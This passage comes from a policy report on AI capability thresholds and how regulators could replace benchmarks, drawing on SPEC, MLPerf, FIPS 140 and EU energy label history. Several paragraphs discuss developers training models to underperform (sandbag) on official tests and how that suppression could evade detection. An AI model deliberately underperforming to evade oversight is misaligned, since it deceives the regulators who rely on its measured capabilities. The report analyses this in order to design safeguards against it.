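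The agency's choice of tests and linking models would affect which developers the law covered, so it should have to publish the data, the code and the margin of error, and run the old and new tests side by side before the old one expires. Developers could then check the calculation and object to it while the old threshold still applied.

The fixed level would also be hard to interpret. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that an overall benchmark score depends on the benchmark as well as the system and doesn't really show what the system can or cannot do. Linking scores across benchmarks removes much of the dependence on one benchmark, but legislators still couldn't tell from "as capable as GPT-5" whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The general level is therefore more suitable as a first filter.

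A fixed level would also cover more and more models as training became more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, though their estimates range from no change to a fiftyfold fall. If the reference level marks the start of a serious danger, the law should also cover these models trained with less compute. If legislators chose the level only because it described the frontier at the time, they will need to raise it. They should do that by openly naming new reference models, so that nobody can raise the level unnoticed while changing a test.

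## SPEC and MLPerf: how industry consortia replace test suites

The computer industry has replaced its main processor benchmark suite six times since 1989, each time starting a new scale and never linking the old scores to the new ones. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit consortium, writes the suites and publishes the results, which buyers use to compare servers. Its members include the companies whose products it tests. High scores help these companies sell machines, and SPEC has had to deal with gaming since its first suite.

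### How a suite works and how long it lasts

A SPEC processor suite is a collection of real programs, such as a chess engine or a model of the atmosphere. SPEC supplies them as source code, the text that programmers write. The tester uses a compiler to turn this into instructions for the processor, so the score depends on the compiler as well as the chip.

For each program, SPEC divides a fixed reference machine's running time by the tested machine's running time. If the reference machine takes 600 seconds and the tested machine takes 200, the ratio is 3. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios. With ten programs, the tester multiplies the ten ratios and takes the tenth root.

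These scores have no ceiling, so a suite doesn't saturate, but it still becomes less useful over time. Machines become so fast that programs finish too quickly to time accurately, or compiler writers learn to speed up the programs in the suite more than other software. *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92* (Case, 1995) gives the example of eqntott, which the fastest machines of the time finished in three seconds. A timing error of a quarter of a second would change its result by about 8%.

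| Suite | Released | Closed to new results |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC89 | October 1989 | Replaced in January 1992 |
| SPEC92 | January 1992 | September 1996 (as planned in 1995) |
| SPEC95 | 1995 | July 2000 |
| CPU2000 | December 1999 | February 2007 |
| CPU2006 | 2006 | January 2018 |
| CPU2017 | June 2017 | November 2026 |
| CPU2026 | May 2026 | Current |

SPEC replaced its first suite after little more than two years, but it kept CPU2006 for about eleven years and CPU2017 for nearly nine. AI benchmarks stop being useful much sooner, so a regulator could copy SPEC's procedures but would have to replace its benchmarks more often.

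### Matrix300

SPEC's first suite had ten programs. Four worked with whole numbers, and six mostly did floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions. One of the six, matrix300, was a short piece of code that ran for a long time. Case reports in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* that some companies made it run at least five times faster with KAP. This tool rearranges a program's calculations before compilation so that the processor can reuse data already in its cache, a small, fast memory. In a May 1992 editorial, Michael Slater put the gain at up to tenfold (Slater (1992)).

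A fivefold speedup on one of six programs raises the floating-point score by 31%, and a tenfold speedup raises it by 47%, even if the other five run no faster.

SPEC dropped matrix300 from its second suite, released in January 1992. IBM's best system had a floating-point score of 160.9 on the old suite and 93.6 on the new one. Slater attributes the drop mainly to the loss of matrix300, but undoing a tenfold gain on one program would only have lowered the score to about 110, so that can't be the whole explanation. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, the same technique had also raised an IBM machine's result on another program, nasa7. SPEC kept a modified nasa7 and added nine new floating-point programs.

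Rearranging calculations to make better use of the cache also helps customers whose software does a lot of matrix arithmetic, and Case considers it an important advance in compilers, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. But the suite gave too much weight to one small program that benefited far more than most software would. Matrix300 also had its input data written into the program, so an aggressive compiler could have worked out much of the answer in advance. In the new suite, every program reads its data from a disk file.

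Replacing the suite did not immediately stop companies from using the old scores. IBM's press releases highlighted its combined score of 100.3 on the 1989 suite. Sun quoted only the new suite for its latest workstation. Slater calls this laudable but adds that Sun had never gained as much from matrix300 as its competitors. Each company chose the version that suited it. Under a legal trigger, companies near the threshold would choose whichever version gave them the lower score.

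The problem soon returned with eqntott, a program that spent about 80% of its time in one very small subroutine. SPEC knew this when it kept eqntott for the 1992 suite, but thought that no compiler could exploit it. Compiler writers found several ways to do so, such as fetching two or four numbers from memory at once, and SPEC left the program out of the 1995 suite. In *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* (1995), Weicker, who was vice-chairman of the SPEC committee that oversaw the suites, concludes that changing benchmarks from time to time makes sense because it reduces the reward for tricks that help only the benchmark.

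Scores also rise without gaming. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* reports that results on the same hardware typically improve as a suite ages, because compilers get better at compiling its programs. If a law set its threshold in SPEC points, a computer could cross it years after it was built, with no change to its hardware.

### Who chooses the programs

The companies being tested largely decide what the test contains. SPEC (2026) lists eleven members of the committee behind the current suite: AMD, Ampere Computing, Arm, Dell, HPE, IBM, IEIT Systems, Intel, Nvidia, Oracle and SiFive. All design or sell processors or computers.

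Under SPEC's policy document (SPEC, 2024), companies, universities and other nonprofits can join a committee, but they must contribute work to have a vote. The recommended minimum is 48 hours a month, and a member that misses two meetings in a row loses its vote until it starts attending again. A motion normally needs more than two-thirds of the votes cast, though a committee can switch to a simple majority. Under the two-thirds rule, if those eleven companies all voted, any four of them could block a decision. This makes it hard for one company to fill the suite with programs that favour its own chips.

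For CPU2026, the committee considered more than 70 applications and chose 38. It turned these into 52 benchmarks, because many applications appear in two versions, one measuring speed on a single job and the other measuring throughput on many. A public search supplied 33 of the candidates, and 24 of those entered the suite. The committee kept some programs from CPU2017 but gave them new data or newer source code, so compiler tuning for the old version may not help with the new one.

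When a committee finishes a suite, all members of its group have four weeks to comment. The committee then votes on whether to recommend the suite, a steering committee elected by the full members decides whether to release it, and SPEC's board gives final approval. Universities that join at the reduced nonprofit rate can vote in the committee that writes the suite but not in steering committee elections.

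### Closing the old suite

SPEC usually stops accepting results from a retired suite six months after giving notice, but its committees can choose any period from three to twelve months. In its policy document, SPEC warns against giving less than three months' notice because that could disrupt the plans of companies that use the suite.

Halfway through a replacement, there is often a transition period when companies can submit results from the old suite only together with results from the new one. In 2000, SPEC required both results to come from the same hardware configuration, and explained that it wanted to fill the new suite's database. In the latest change, SPEC began to require paired results three months after it announced CPU2026, and it retired CPU2017 on November 17, 2026. Companies can still publish new CPU2017 results themselves, but they must state plainly that the suite has been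 retired.

SPEC provides no formula for converting old scores into new ones. The suites differ in their programs, data, rules and reference machines, and a computer that gains a lot from one change may gain little from another. In tests of unreleased versions of CPU2026, its scores correlated with those on CPU2017, but far from perfectly. ServeTheHome, a website that reviews servers, found that overall scores on CPU2026 were consistently about half those on CPU2017. Much of that gap comes from CPU2026's faster reference machine.

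According to Case, SPEC's committee considered choosing a scaling factor in 1995 that would make scores on the new suite look like those on the old one. It decided against this partly because very different numbers make a mislabelled result easy to spot. For example, an ordinary 100-MHz Pentium computer could not have scored 100 on the 1995 suite or 2.5 on the 1992 suite. SPEC's fair-use rules forbid comparisons between CPU2026 results and those from other benchmarks (SPEC).

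This works for SPEC because a buyer choosing between two servers only needs results for both on the same suite. A regulator would have to link the two scales. SPEC's paired results are the data it would need, and companies produce them at their own expense. A law could similarly require that, for three months, any developer reporting a score on the old test also report one on the new test, with the same model and settings.

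### The rule against special treatment

Under its rules for CPU2026, SPEC lets companies tune their compilers only if the improvement also helps "a class of programs larger than the SPEC benchmarks". It bans any "benchmark special", its term for an optimisation aimed too narrowly at SPEC's own programs.

An unusually high result on one program may be a warning sign, but it can also come from a legitimate improvement. In 1995, Weicker suggested checking that the compiler still produces correct code for every other program, and that it also speeds up programs that are similar but not identical to the benchmark. This can be tested by writing a slightly altered version of the benchmark and examining how the compiler handles it.

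The 2026 rules go into more detail. An optimisation is a benchmark special if, for example:

- it recognises a SPEC program by its name or file path;
- the compiler contains parts of the SPEC program's source code or data; or
- it depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation.

However, an optimisation is acceptable if it makes at least part of one independently written, widely used program more than 1.75% faster. The tester runs that code ten times with the optimisation and ten times without it, and compares the medians. If an optimisation meets both standards or neither, the committee has to weigh less exact evidence, such as whether the optimisation requires conditions so specific that no real program would meet them.

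A regulator could use a similar check for AI models that seem to underperform. If a model fails the official hacking tasks but completes similar tasks by independent security researchers, its developer may have trained it to do badly on the official test. The comparison would need many tasks of similar difficulty, because an AI model's results vary more than a program's running time.

### How rivals check the results

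SPEC has no independent auditor, and its rules for CPU2026 assume that the tester is honest. It relies on disclosure and on competitors.

A company that wants SPEC to publish a result must describe the hardware, the software and every setting that affects performance. The other committee members then have about two weeks to examine the result. The main reviewer should not have supplied any technology that affected it. If the committee rejects the result, the company can appeal to the steering committee and then to the board.

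Companies can also publish results without this review. Any SPEC member can then demand the complete record of the test. The company must hand it over within ten working days, and the record becomes public. SPEC gives the example of a company that advertises a score of 1,000. A competitor obtains the record, finds that the machine used 50 chips, and can then advertise that its own machine scores 999 with only 25.

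If SPEC finds that a published result broke the rules, it normally replaces the numbers with "NC" (non-compliant) and adds the reason. It keeps the page online so the history stays visible.

### The Intel compiler

In 2024 SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,600 published CPU2017 results, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. The results came from an Intel compiler with an optimisation aimed at one program, xalancbmk, which converts documents from one format to another. SPEC ruled that the optimisation relied on "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" and was of little use for other software. SPEC decided to publish no more results that used the optimisation.

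ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* shows how the optimisation affected the results. It compares an HPE server whose result had the warning with a Dell server that had newer, faster Intel processors of almost the same design and a later compiler without the optimisation. The Dell server was faster on nine of the ten programs but noticeably slower on xalancbmk.

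ServeTheHome estimates that Intel's results were a single-digit percentage higher. If that refers to the overall score, the effect on xalancbmk must have been much larger, because when only one of ten programs speeds up, it has to run about 63% faster to raise the mean by 5%.

The warning came more than a year after one of the affected results, which is dated December 2022 in SPEC's database (SPEC, 2022). By then, Intel had already removed the optimisation from the compiler used to launch its next generation of processors. SPEC kept the old results for historical reference, although some headlines suggested otherwise, and ServeTheHome could still compare the individual scores.

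TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal SPEC audit. Intel's rivals AMD, Arm and Nvidia now sit on the committee, and competitors had a strong incentive to find the problem. Ordinary review still let through thousands of results, probably because reviewers see a compiler's settings and the resulting times but not its internal workings. An AI developer's training methods are at least as hard to inspect from outside. A law that relied on peer review alone could miss the same kind of gaming for a year, which is most of the useful life of some AI benchmarks.

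### MLPerf

MLCommons, a consortium that includes chipmakers, cloud companies and universities, uses similar methods for MLPerf, its benchmarks for AI hardware and software. MLPerf measures how fast a system handles AI work, not how capable a model is. Its training benchmarks time how long a system takes to train a particular model to a set quality, and its inference benchmarks measure how quickly a system runs a trained model.

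Companies submit MLPerf results in numbered rounds, usually two a year for each of the main suites, so every result belongs to a dated edition with its own rules. Before each round, working groups of members decide which workloads to add or retire, and they tend to replace a few at a time. Version 5.0 of the training suite, in June 2025, replaced a workload based on GPT-3 with one based on Llama 3.1 405B, a newer and larger model. Version 5.1, in November, replaced BERT, a language model from 2018, with a small version of Llama 3.1. Because the other workloads could continue, this approach is less disruptive than SPEC's practice of replacing everything at once.

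Each MLPerf round has two divisions. In the closed division, companies must use a model equivalent to the official one, so that differences in the results come from the systems. In the open division, they may change the model or the method to show what else is possible.

This division would suit capability tests too. A fixed procedure makes scores comparable but can badly understate the capability of a new kind of model, as it did with DeepSeek-R1 in the EU exercise. A regulator could run every model under the fixed procedure and then let independent testers seek a higher score by any reasonable method. If the higher score counted in law, a developer would gain nothing from a model that did badly only under the fixed procedure.

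Before MLCommons publishes a round of results, participating companies review one another's submissions, including the code, and can object to them. The inference rules also provide for audits of selected submissions, and for compliance tests to detect shortcuts such as storing and reusing answers. Selecting submissions at random helps because a company can't follow the rules only in the results its rivals are likely to question.

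### AILuminate

MLCommons also produces AILuminate, which tests AI models themselves. It measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts. Half are practice prompts for developers, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official test. Other AI models judge the answers, and the chatbot receives one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent".

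The middle grades depend on a reference system built from two openly available models. A chatbot is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference, and "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many. MLCommons expands the benchmark in numbered versions. Version 1.1 added French prompts in February 2025. A new version can change both the prompts and the reference, so a grade means little without its version number.

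AILuminate could not serve as a capability trigger, because a weak model that refuses almost everything can get a good grade. But its two sets of prompts are useful because a gap between a chatbot's results on them can reveal contamination. A regulator using a capability threshold would also have to watch for models that do suspiciously badly on the practice tasks.

A developer could use practice tasks to estimate its score before launch, which it cannot do with the classified US benchmark. It could also learn from them which kinds of ability to suppress. If it trained its model to do badly at everything resembling the practice tasks, the model's score on the hidden tasks would fall too, so comparing the two scores would not reveal the suppression.

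### Rivals as enforcers of a law

SPEC's members police one another because an inflated score can take sales from the others. AI developers would have some reason to do the same under a benchmark trigger, since a developer that pays for audits and security has an interest in exposing a competitor that avoids those costs by underperforming on the test.

That motive is weaker if the duties cost far less than the sales at stake. It also applies only to individual results. When companies decide what the test should contain, nearly all of them would gain from tasks that their models fail or from a high threshold. SPEC's two-thirds majority requirement guards against one company's self-interest, but it would not guard against an interest that most members share. Under a law, developers could suggest tasks and review each other's results, but a public body should choose the tasks, the threshold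 and the date of each new version.

Competitors would also find it harder to check an AI result than a SPEC result. SPEC requires the tested components to be on sale within a set time so that others can repeat the test. A rival can use a released AI model, but usually only with its safeguards in place, and can't use a model that the developer keeps for its own staff. The regulator would have to obtain these internal models and the versions without safeguards, and could then give vetted outside testers access to them.

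Some of SPEC's rules would help a company that wanted a low score. When SPEC launches a suite, a committee can let the companies that submit the first results see one another's scores for 24 hours and withdraw their own if they are embarrassing. In a legal test, a developer could use the same right to withdraw a score that was too high. SPEC's main penalty, replacing a score with "NC", hurts a company that wants to advertise its result, but a developer hoping to avoid the law would be glad to have no valid score. The law would have to treat a model whose score was replaced as above the threshold until its developer produced a valid result.

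## Cryptographic modules and energy labels: changing a test that the law relies on

SPEC can retire a suite on a few months' notice because most people who rely on its scores are buyers comparing computers. Replacing a test is harder once a law depends on it, but the United States and the EU have both done it. US agencies must use encryption products that have passed a federal test, which changed versions between 2019 and 2026. The EU requires shops to display an energy grade on household appliances, and in 2021 it began replacing the grading scale because too many products had reached the top.

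### Dated and undated references

A law can refer to an outside document in two ways. A dated reference fixes one edition, such as "version 3 of the test, published in May 2026". An undated reference follows the latest edition, whatever its publisher puts in it. If the publisher replaces version 3 with a harder version 4, the harder test immediately applies under any law with an undated reference.

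US federal agencies have to use dated references. An agency can make an outside document binding by citing it in a regulation instead of reprinting it, which is called "incorporation by reference". Under part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), incorporation "is limited to the edition of the publication that is approved", so later revisions have no legal effect. The agency must give the title, date and edition, and state where people can get a copy, according to the current text on eCFR, the government's online version of the code. The Director of the Federal Register must approve the reference informally when the agency proposes the rule and formally when it issues the final one (eCFR's *When will the Director approve a publication?*).

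One reason for these rules is to give companies notice of changes. Under an undated reference, a company could start breaking the law as soon as a publisher posted a new version of the standard. Another reason is accountability, since voters can't remove a standards committee that makes a bad decision.

Letting private bodies make law also raises a constitutional objection, especially when they compete with the companies they would bind. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set working hours for the whole industry. Private bodies can still advise, and in 2025 the Court upheld a telecommunications scheme in which a private company calculates figures, because a federal agency makes the final decision. A law that applied "the latest edition" of a benchmark run by AI developers would look more like the coal law, unless a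 public agency reviewed and adopted each edition, which would bring it closer to the telecommunications scheme.

The EU has similar limits. Legislators must settle the essential elements of a law but can leave details to the Commission's delegated acts. *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017), which governs energy labels, lists what those acts may specify for each type of product, including the grades, the label's design and the measurement methods. The Commission must consult manufacturers, retailers, and consumer and environmental groups. Its power to adopt these acts lasts six years at a time and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

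European standards bodies write most of the detailed measurement methods. The Commission publishes a reference to each accepted standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the law presumes that a manufacturer following that standard has measured its product correctly. A standards body can issue a new edition at any time, but the presumption doesn't cover that edition until the Commission publishes a reference to it. If no standard is ready when the rules begin to apply, the Commission publishes a temporary method itself.

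### A benchmark basket revised every six months

Suppose a US regulation names a particular edition of a basket of benchmarks, the basket's maintainer revises it every six months, and each change to the regulation takes a year. The regulation would adopt the first edition on the day the third came out. An undated reference, which always means the latest edition, would avoid this delay, but the maintainer could then change which companies the law covers by choosing easier or harder tasks.

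The EU's treatment of standards suggests a compromise. The statute would fix the level of capability, and a public agency would keep an official list of accepted benchmark editions, each with a start date and a threshold equivalent to that level. The law would presume that a model scoring below the threshold on a listed edition was outside its scope, unless the agency had evidence that the developer had understated the model's ability. Every reference would still be dated, but adding an edition would require a published notice instead of a new regulation. The agency could also remove a faulty edition within days.

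The Commission might be able to create such a list under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which gives it the power to supplement benchmarks. In the US, Congress would probably need to authorise the list explicitly. Otherwise a company that came under the law because of a new edition could argue that the agency had changed a rule without the required public consultation.

### How the cryptography test works

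A cryptographic module is hardware or software that performs encryption, such as the chip in a self-encrypting drive or the library that secures a website's connections. Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140 sets the security requirements for modules that US agencies use. NIST, the federal standards agency, runs the testing programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

A company pays an accredited independent laboratory to test its module, and the programme's staff review the laboratory's report. If they approve it, they issue a certificate and put the module on an "active" list. On its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page, NIST treats encryption that has not been validated as equivalent to no encryption.

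FIPS 140-3, the current version, uses a dated reference. It takes its security requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012. In August 2015, NIST asked for comments on adopting that edition (NIST, *2016-2014 Notices*, 2016), and modules still have to meet the 2012 text in 2026.

### Seven years from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The Secretary of Commerce approves FIPS 140-3 |
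| September 2020 | The programme begins accepting modules under FIPS 140-3 |
| September 2021 | Original deadline for new modules under FIPS 140-2 |
| April 2022 | The programme stops accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2, after an extension |
| June 2024 | The programme begins issuing two-year interim certificates |
| September 21, 2026 | The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates move to the historical list |

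The extension to April 2022 was for companies that had signed a contract with a laboratory by mid-June 2021, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. This limit was sensible because those companies had already paid for tests under the old version, while companies that had not started could use the new one.

NIST moved this intermediate deadline but kept the final one. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020), an archived version of the programme's page, already gave September 21, 2026 as the date for the remaining certificates, so companies had six years' notice.

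They still could not all get through in time. The archived page mentions a "significant backlog" that existed even before the first FIPS 140-3 submissions arrived. The new version made few major technical changes, but it did change how the programme and the laboratories worked. NIST also released its guidance on applying the standard only one day before submissions opened, so much of the delay was probably administrative.

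To shorten the queue, NIST offered interim certificates to companies that had submitted modules before 2024. These lasted two years instead of five and followed a less rigorous review, according to *final call to submit for interim validation*, a notice from the testing laboratory atsec. The offer closed in December 2024. Interim certificates got products to agencies sooner, but one issued in June 2024 would have expired in June 2026, so a company could need a second review just as the old version was ending.

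In July 2026, two months before the deadline, 614 modules had full FIPS 140-3 certificates. Another 285 were under review and 234 were still in laboratories, according to the federal cloud programme FedRAMP. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for one Intel module shows that it spent 250 days in the queue before its review began, and that 341 days passed before it reached the final stage.

### What happened on September 21

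NIST seems to have kept to its date. On September 21, Ivezic (2026) reported in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* that the certificates were moving to historical status that day.

NIST tells agencies not to include modules listed as "historical" in new procurements, but lets them decide whether to keep using such modules after assessing the risk. An agency that already has a thousand encrypted radios can therefore keep them, but it should not choose the same model for a new system. But if NIST revokes a module's certificate, agencies must stop using it. The law thus treats a product that passed an outdated test differently from one that should not have a certificate at all.

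Cloud companies whose new modules were still in the queue could stay with the old module, whose certificate was now historical, or switch early to the new one, which had no certificate yet. Their only other option was to switch to a different module that already had a certificate. FedRAMP allowed either of the first two but told companies to record it as an open vulnerability, and said it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here" about which to choose.

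By November 30 the number of modules under review had fallen to 181, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026). About 50 of the 172 modules listed individually were waiting for the laboratory to answer reviewers' comments, not for the government. One company's drive had been pending review since August 2025, but NIST may not have caused the delay, because a review can't start until the laboratory pays a fee.

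The test can also delay better products. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Its certificate arrived about 19 months later, in November 2026 (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). Browsers already use such algorithms, but in December only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records in Hurst's collection covered either of the two algorithms he looked for. Even after certification, an agency may have to wait for each product's maker to include the new version.

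Nineteen months is longer than SWE-bench Verified lasted. A regulator that took as long to review AI test results might not announce that a model had crossed the threshold until after the benchmark had gone out of use. But it would have far fewer products to review, and a few dozen frontier models a year is manageable, provided the regulator hires and trains its testers before it changes the test.

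### Replacing one part at a time

Between versions, NIST also retires individual algorithms. For each one, it can set a last day for companies to submit new modules that use the algorithm and a date when existing modules that use it become historical. For some older methods of agreeing on a secret key, NIST set these dates 18 months apart, at the end of 2020 and on July 1, 2022. For some other algorithms, it stopped new submissions but let existing certificates continue.

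A regulator could manage a benchmark basket in the same way. If one test became contaminated, the regulator could immediately stop accepting new results from it and decide separately what to do about models already classified using it. If the contamination had raised a few scores slightly, the old classifications could stand until their normal expiry. If it had moved several models across the threshold, the regulator should retest them.

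Since 2017 NIST has also given certificates an expiry date, normally five years after validation. Before that, certificates could remain active indefinitely, and some issued under FIPS 140-1 were still on the active list more than 15 years after FIPS 140-2 replaced it. A decision that an AI model is below the threshold should probably expire too, but much sooner, because better tools can make the same model more capable.

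Software updates are a harder problem, because a certificate covers one version of a module. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read secret keys. The programme stopped certifying new modules that contained the flaw and had to arrange for companies to repair and revalidate existing ones quickly. AI developers update their models often, and a law that required a full test after every change could discourage them from fixing safety problems. The law could instead let them release urgent fixes immediately and test the updated model afterwards.

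### How the energy label filled up at the top

The EU's energy label originally graded appliances from A to G. As appliances improved, the EU added classes above A, up to A+++, instead of making A harder to reach. Manufacturers kept making their products more efficient, partly to earn better grades, while other EU rules removed the least efficient ones from the market. By 2017, some types of product were available only or mostly in the top classes.

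The label was then much less useful. A shopper might reasonably assume that an A+ appliance was excellent, when it could be among the least efficient on sale. Labels also differed in their top class, which was A for some products and A+++ for others.

In 2015 the Commission proposed returning to an A to G scale and creating a procedure for adjusting it (Wilson, 2017, *Framework for energy efficiency labelling*). Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation two years later. They called the adjustment "rescaling", which means making every class harder to reach.

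### A saturation rule in law

Under Article 11 of the regulation, the Commission must review a label if it estimates that either of these conditions holds and that the technology can improve further:

- 30% of the units sold in the EU are in class A; or
- 50% of the units sold are in classes A and B combined.

If Europeans buy ten million washing machines in a year, three million in class A would be enough to require a review. So would one million in class A and four million in class B. But if 2.9 million were in A and 2 million in B, the Commission would not have to act.

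This rule can start a review while the label still works. When 30% of sales are in class A, shoppers can still tell good products from bad ones. The saturation rule that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for AI benchmarks would take effect only once the three best models are within a point of the ceiling. If a law had instead required a review once the best score on SWE-bench Verified passed 70%, the review would have begun by August 2025, six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

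The rule is based on sales, so a manufacturer can't trigger a review by listing dozens of efficient models that nobody buys. Sales figures are harder to obtain than test results, though. The EU keeps a public database of appliances and their measured performance, but the Commission still has to estimate how many of each model people bought.

A new scale must start with class A empty. The Commission must set the boundaries so that it expects most models to take at least ten years to reach A. If it expects faster progress, it must leave both A and B empty. The regulation also covers the opposite failure, requiring the Commission to find out what has prevented the label from working if neither condition is met within eight years. AI benchmarks need a similar check, because a test that every model fails for years may be broken or may measure something nobody is working on.

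Legislators set a final deadline of August 2030 for moving heaters to the new scale, seven years later than for most products. The best fossil-fuel heaters were in class A, and the higher classes were for renewable technologies, which often cost much more. Legislators wanted to keep promoting the best fossil-fuel heaters for a while, so the deadline was a choice about which products to encourage as well as a technical decision.

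### How rescaling has worked since 2021

The Commission began with a priority group that included washing machines, dishwashers and fridges. It completed their new scales in March 2019, four months after the legal deadline, and shops began displaying the labels on March 1, 2021. The European Commission (2026) reports that it also had to correct technical problems in the rules, which it did "just in time". Tumble dryers followed on July 1, 2025.

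The new boundaries for the priority group were settled two years before the labels appeared, which gave manufacturers time to design products to meet them. If a regulator published an AI benchmark's tasks that far ahead, developers could train on them, and the benchmark might no longer be a reliable measure of capability by the time it came into use.

As of December 2026, the Commission seems not to have put a second new scale into use for any of these products, which is unsurprising given how long the procedure can take. Once the Commission estimates that a label has met one of the conditions, it has three years to present a study. It must then adopt a delegated act and give companies time to prepare, which was about 18 months under the regulation's general timetable for the first rescaling. The study and preparation periods alone can total about four and a half years. That may suit washing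 machines, but several generations of AI benchmarks could stop being useful in that time.

### A fixed date or a measure of the market

NIST set a final FIPS 140-2 deadline and kept to it regardless of how well the old test still worked, so agencies and companies could budget for it. But a fixed date can't adjust to surprises. If researchers had found a serious weakness in the old standard in 2022, waiting until 2026 would have been dangerous. And when the date came, hundreds of replacement products were not ready.

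The EU's measure responds to the market, so a fast-moving product can get a new scale sooner than a slow one. But companies can't know in advance when the change will come. The Commission also has discretion over the estimate of sales and the forecast of technical progress, and manufacturers with many products in class A have a reason to lobby for a late review.

For AI benchmarks, a law could use both methods, requiring a new edition at least once a year and an earlier one if the best models passed a set score or an audit found too many faulty tasks. Developers would then know the latest possible date for the next edition. In either case, the agency would need a replacement that it had already tested, because the three years the EU allows for a study would be too long. It could develop the next edition while the current one was in use, as the makers of school exams do.

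NIST adopted a new document and new procedures but kept most of the technical requirements, so a good module could usually qualify under either version. The EU deliberately raised the level required for each class, so an appliance could drop several classes without using any more electricity. That does no harm on a label, which only has to separate better products from worse ones.

Raising the threshold in a safety law would exempt some models from its duties even though they were as capable as before. A law could still use the 30% rule to trigger a review. If 30% of newly released models exceeded the threshold, the agency would have to examine whether they were all dangerous enough to justify the duties. If they were, the threshold should stay the same, however many models exceeded it.

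Changing the scale also affects other laws that refer to it. A subsidy for "class A" fridges would reach nobody on the first day of a new scale, because class A would be empty. The EU regulation avoids this by directing national incentives at the two highest classes that contain a significant number of products, or at higher classes if the product's own rules specify them. Procurement rules or insurance contracts that refer to an AI capability score would need similar wording, or would have to specify the benchmark edition.

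### Products tested under the old version

When the energy label changes, shops have to relabel appliances, but nobody has to alter the appliances themselves. For four months before the change, manufacturers normally supply both labels. Shops may not display the new label before the date of the change, and then have 14 working days to replace the old labels in the shop and online. The European Union lets shops sell some leftover stock under the old label for another nine months, for example when the manufacturer has gone out of business.

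The change of energy labels was much quicker than the change of cryptography test because no official has to approve each appliance first. Manufacturers measure their own products, and national authorities check some of them afterwards. Under a benchmark trigger, developers would have a stronger motive than appliance manufacturers to report a false result, and they could manipulate scores during the change. A regulator that ran the tests itself would need a longer transition period than a shop does, but far less than seven years.

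The label rules also specify which version counts. Manufacturers prepare both labels, but shoppers see the old scale until the changeover date and the new one soon afterwards. Under the FIPS transition, companies could choose between versions for some time, and agencies could buy products certified under either until September 2026. That was reasonable for encryption because both versions required good security. AI developers near a threshold would choose the version on which they scored lower, so a law should give only one version legal effect on any day, even while it requires results on both.

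The regulator would also have to decide what to do with models already in use. Under the NIST approach, a model that was found safe on the old test could stay in its existing uses, but companies could not put it into new products without a new result. Hospitals and banks would not have to replace a working system, but the approach would do little about a dangerous model, because existing users could misuse it as easily as new customers.

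The label approach, which gives every product on sale a new grade, seems safer for a capability threshold and would not cost much. At the EU experts' suggested limit of $1,000 per run, running six benchmarks on 40 models would cost at most $240,000. Models that have left the market would be harder to deal with, especially open-weight models that thousands of people have already downloaded. Retesting could still reveal the danger, but changing the developer's duties would not remove the copies people already have.

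A developer whose model crossed the threshold only because of the retest would also need time to comply. It could start reporting serious incidents within days but would need longer to write a safety framework or arrange an audit. The law could give it four months for those, as the EU gives manufacturers to prepare new labels. If the new test had revealed a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, the law could require basic precautions in the meantime.

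## Car emissions: gaming a legal test and its replacement

The EU limits the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, measured in a laboratory test. It began replacing that test in 2017, and within a year the European Commission had evidence that manufacturers were exaggerating their emissions on the new one. Manufacturers had spent years getting their figures on the old test as low as possible, but results from the new test would help set later targets, and high early figures would make those targets easier to meet.

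### The old test and the road

The old test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which dates from the 1970s. A driver ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds for 11 km, while the rollers imitated the resistance of air and road. The fixed pattern made results easy to compare, but engineers also knew exactly which speeds and accelerations the test would cover.

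Manufacturers could also prepare the car to do well in the test. They could fully charge the battery beforehand, so that the engine burned less fuel generating electricity, and the air conditioning stayed off. They also supplied the figures for the rollers' resistance, which were lower than those independent testers measured. Much of this was legal. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, points out that the NEDC was not designed to measure average fuel consumption.

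In a later report in the same series, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared official figures with data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, from sources such as fuel cards, drivers' logs and magazine tests. In 2001 new cars emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the test. By 2017 the gap was 39%. The yearly figures below use only the logs of drivers on a German website, which give a slightly smaller gap:

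| Year | Official average (g/km) | Estimated average on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

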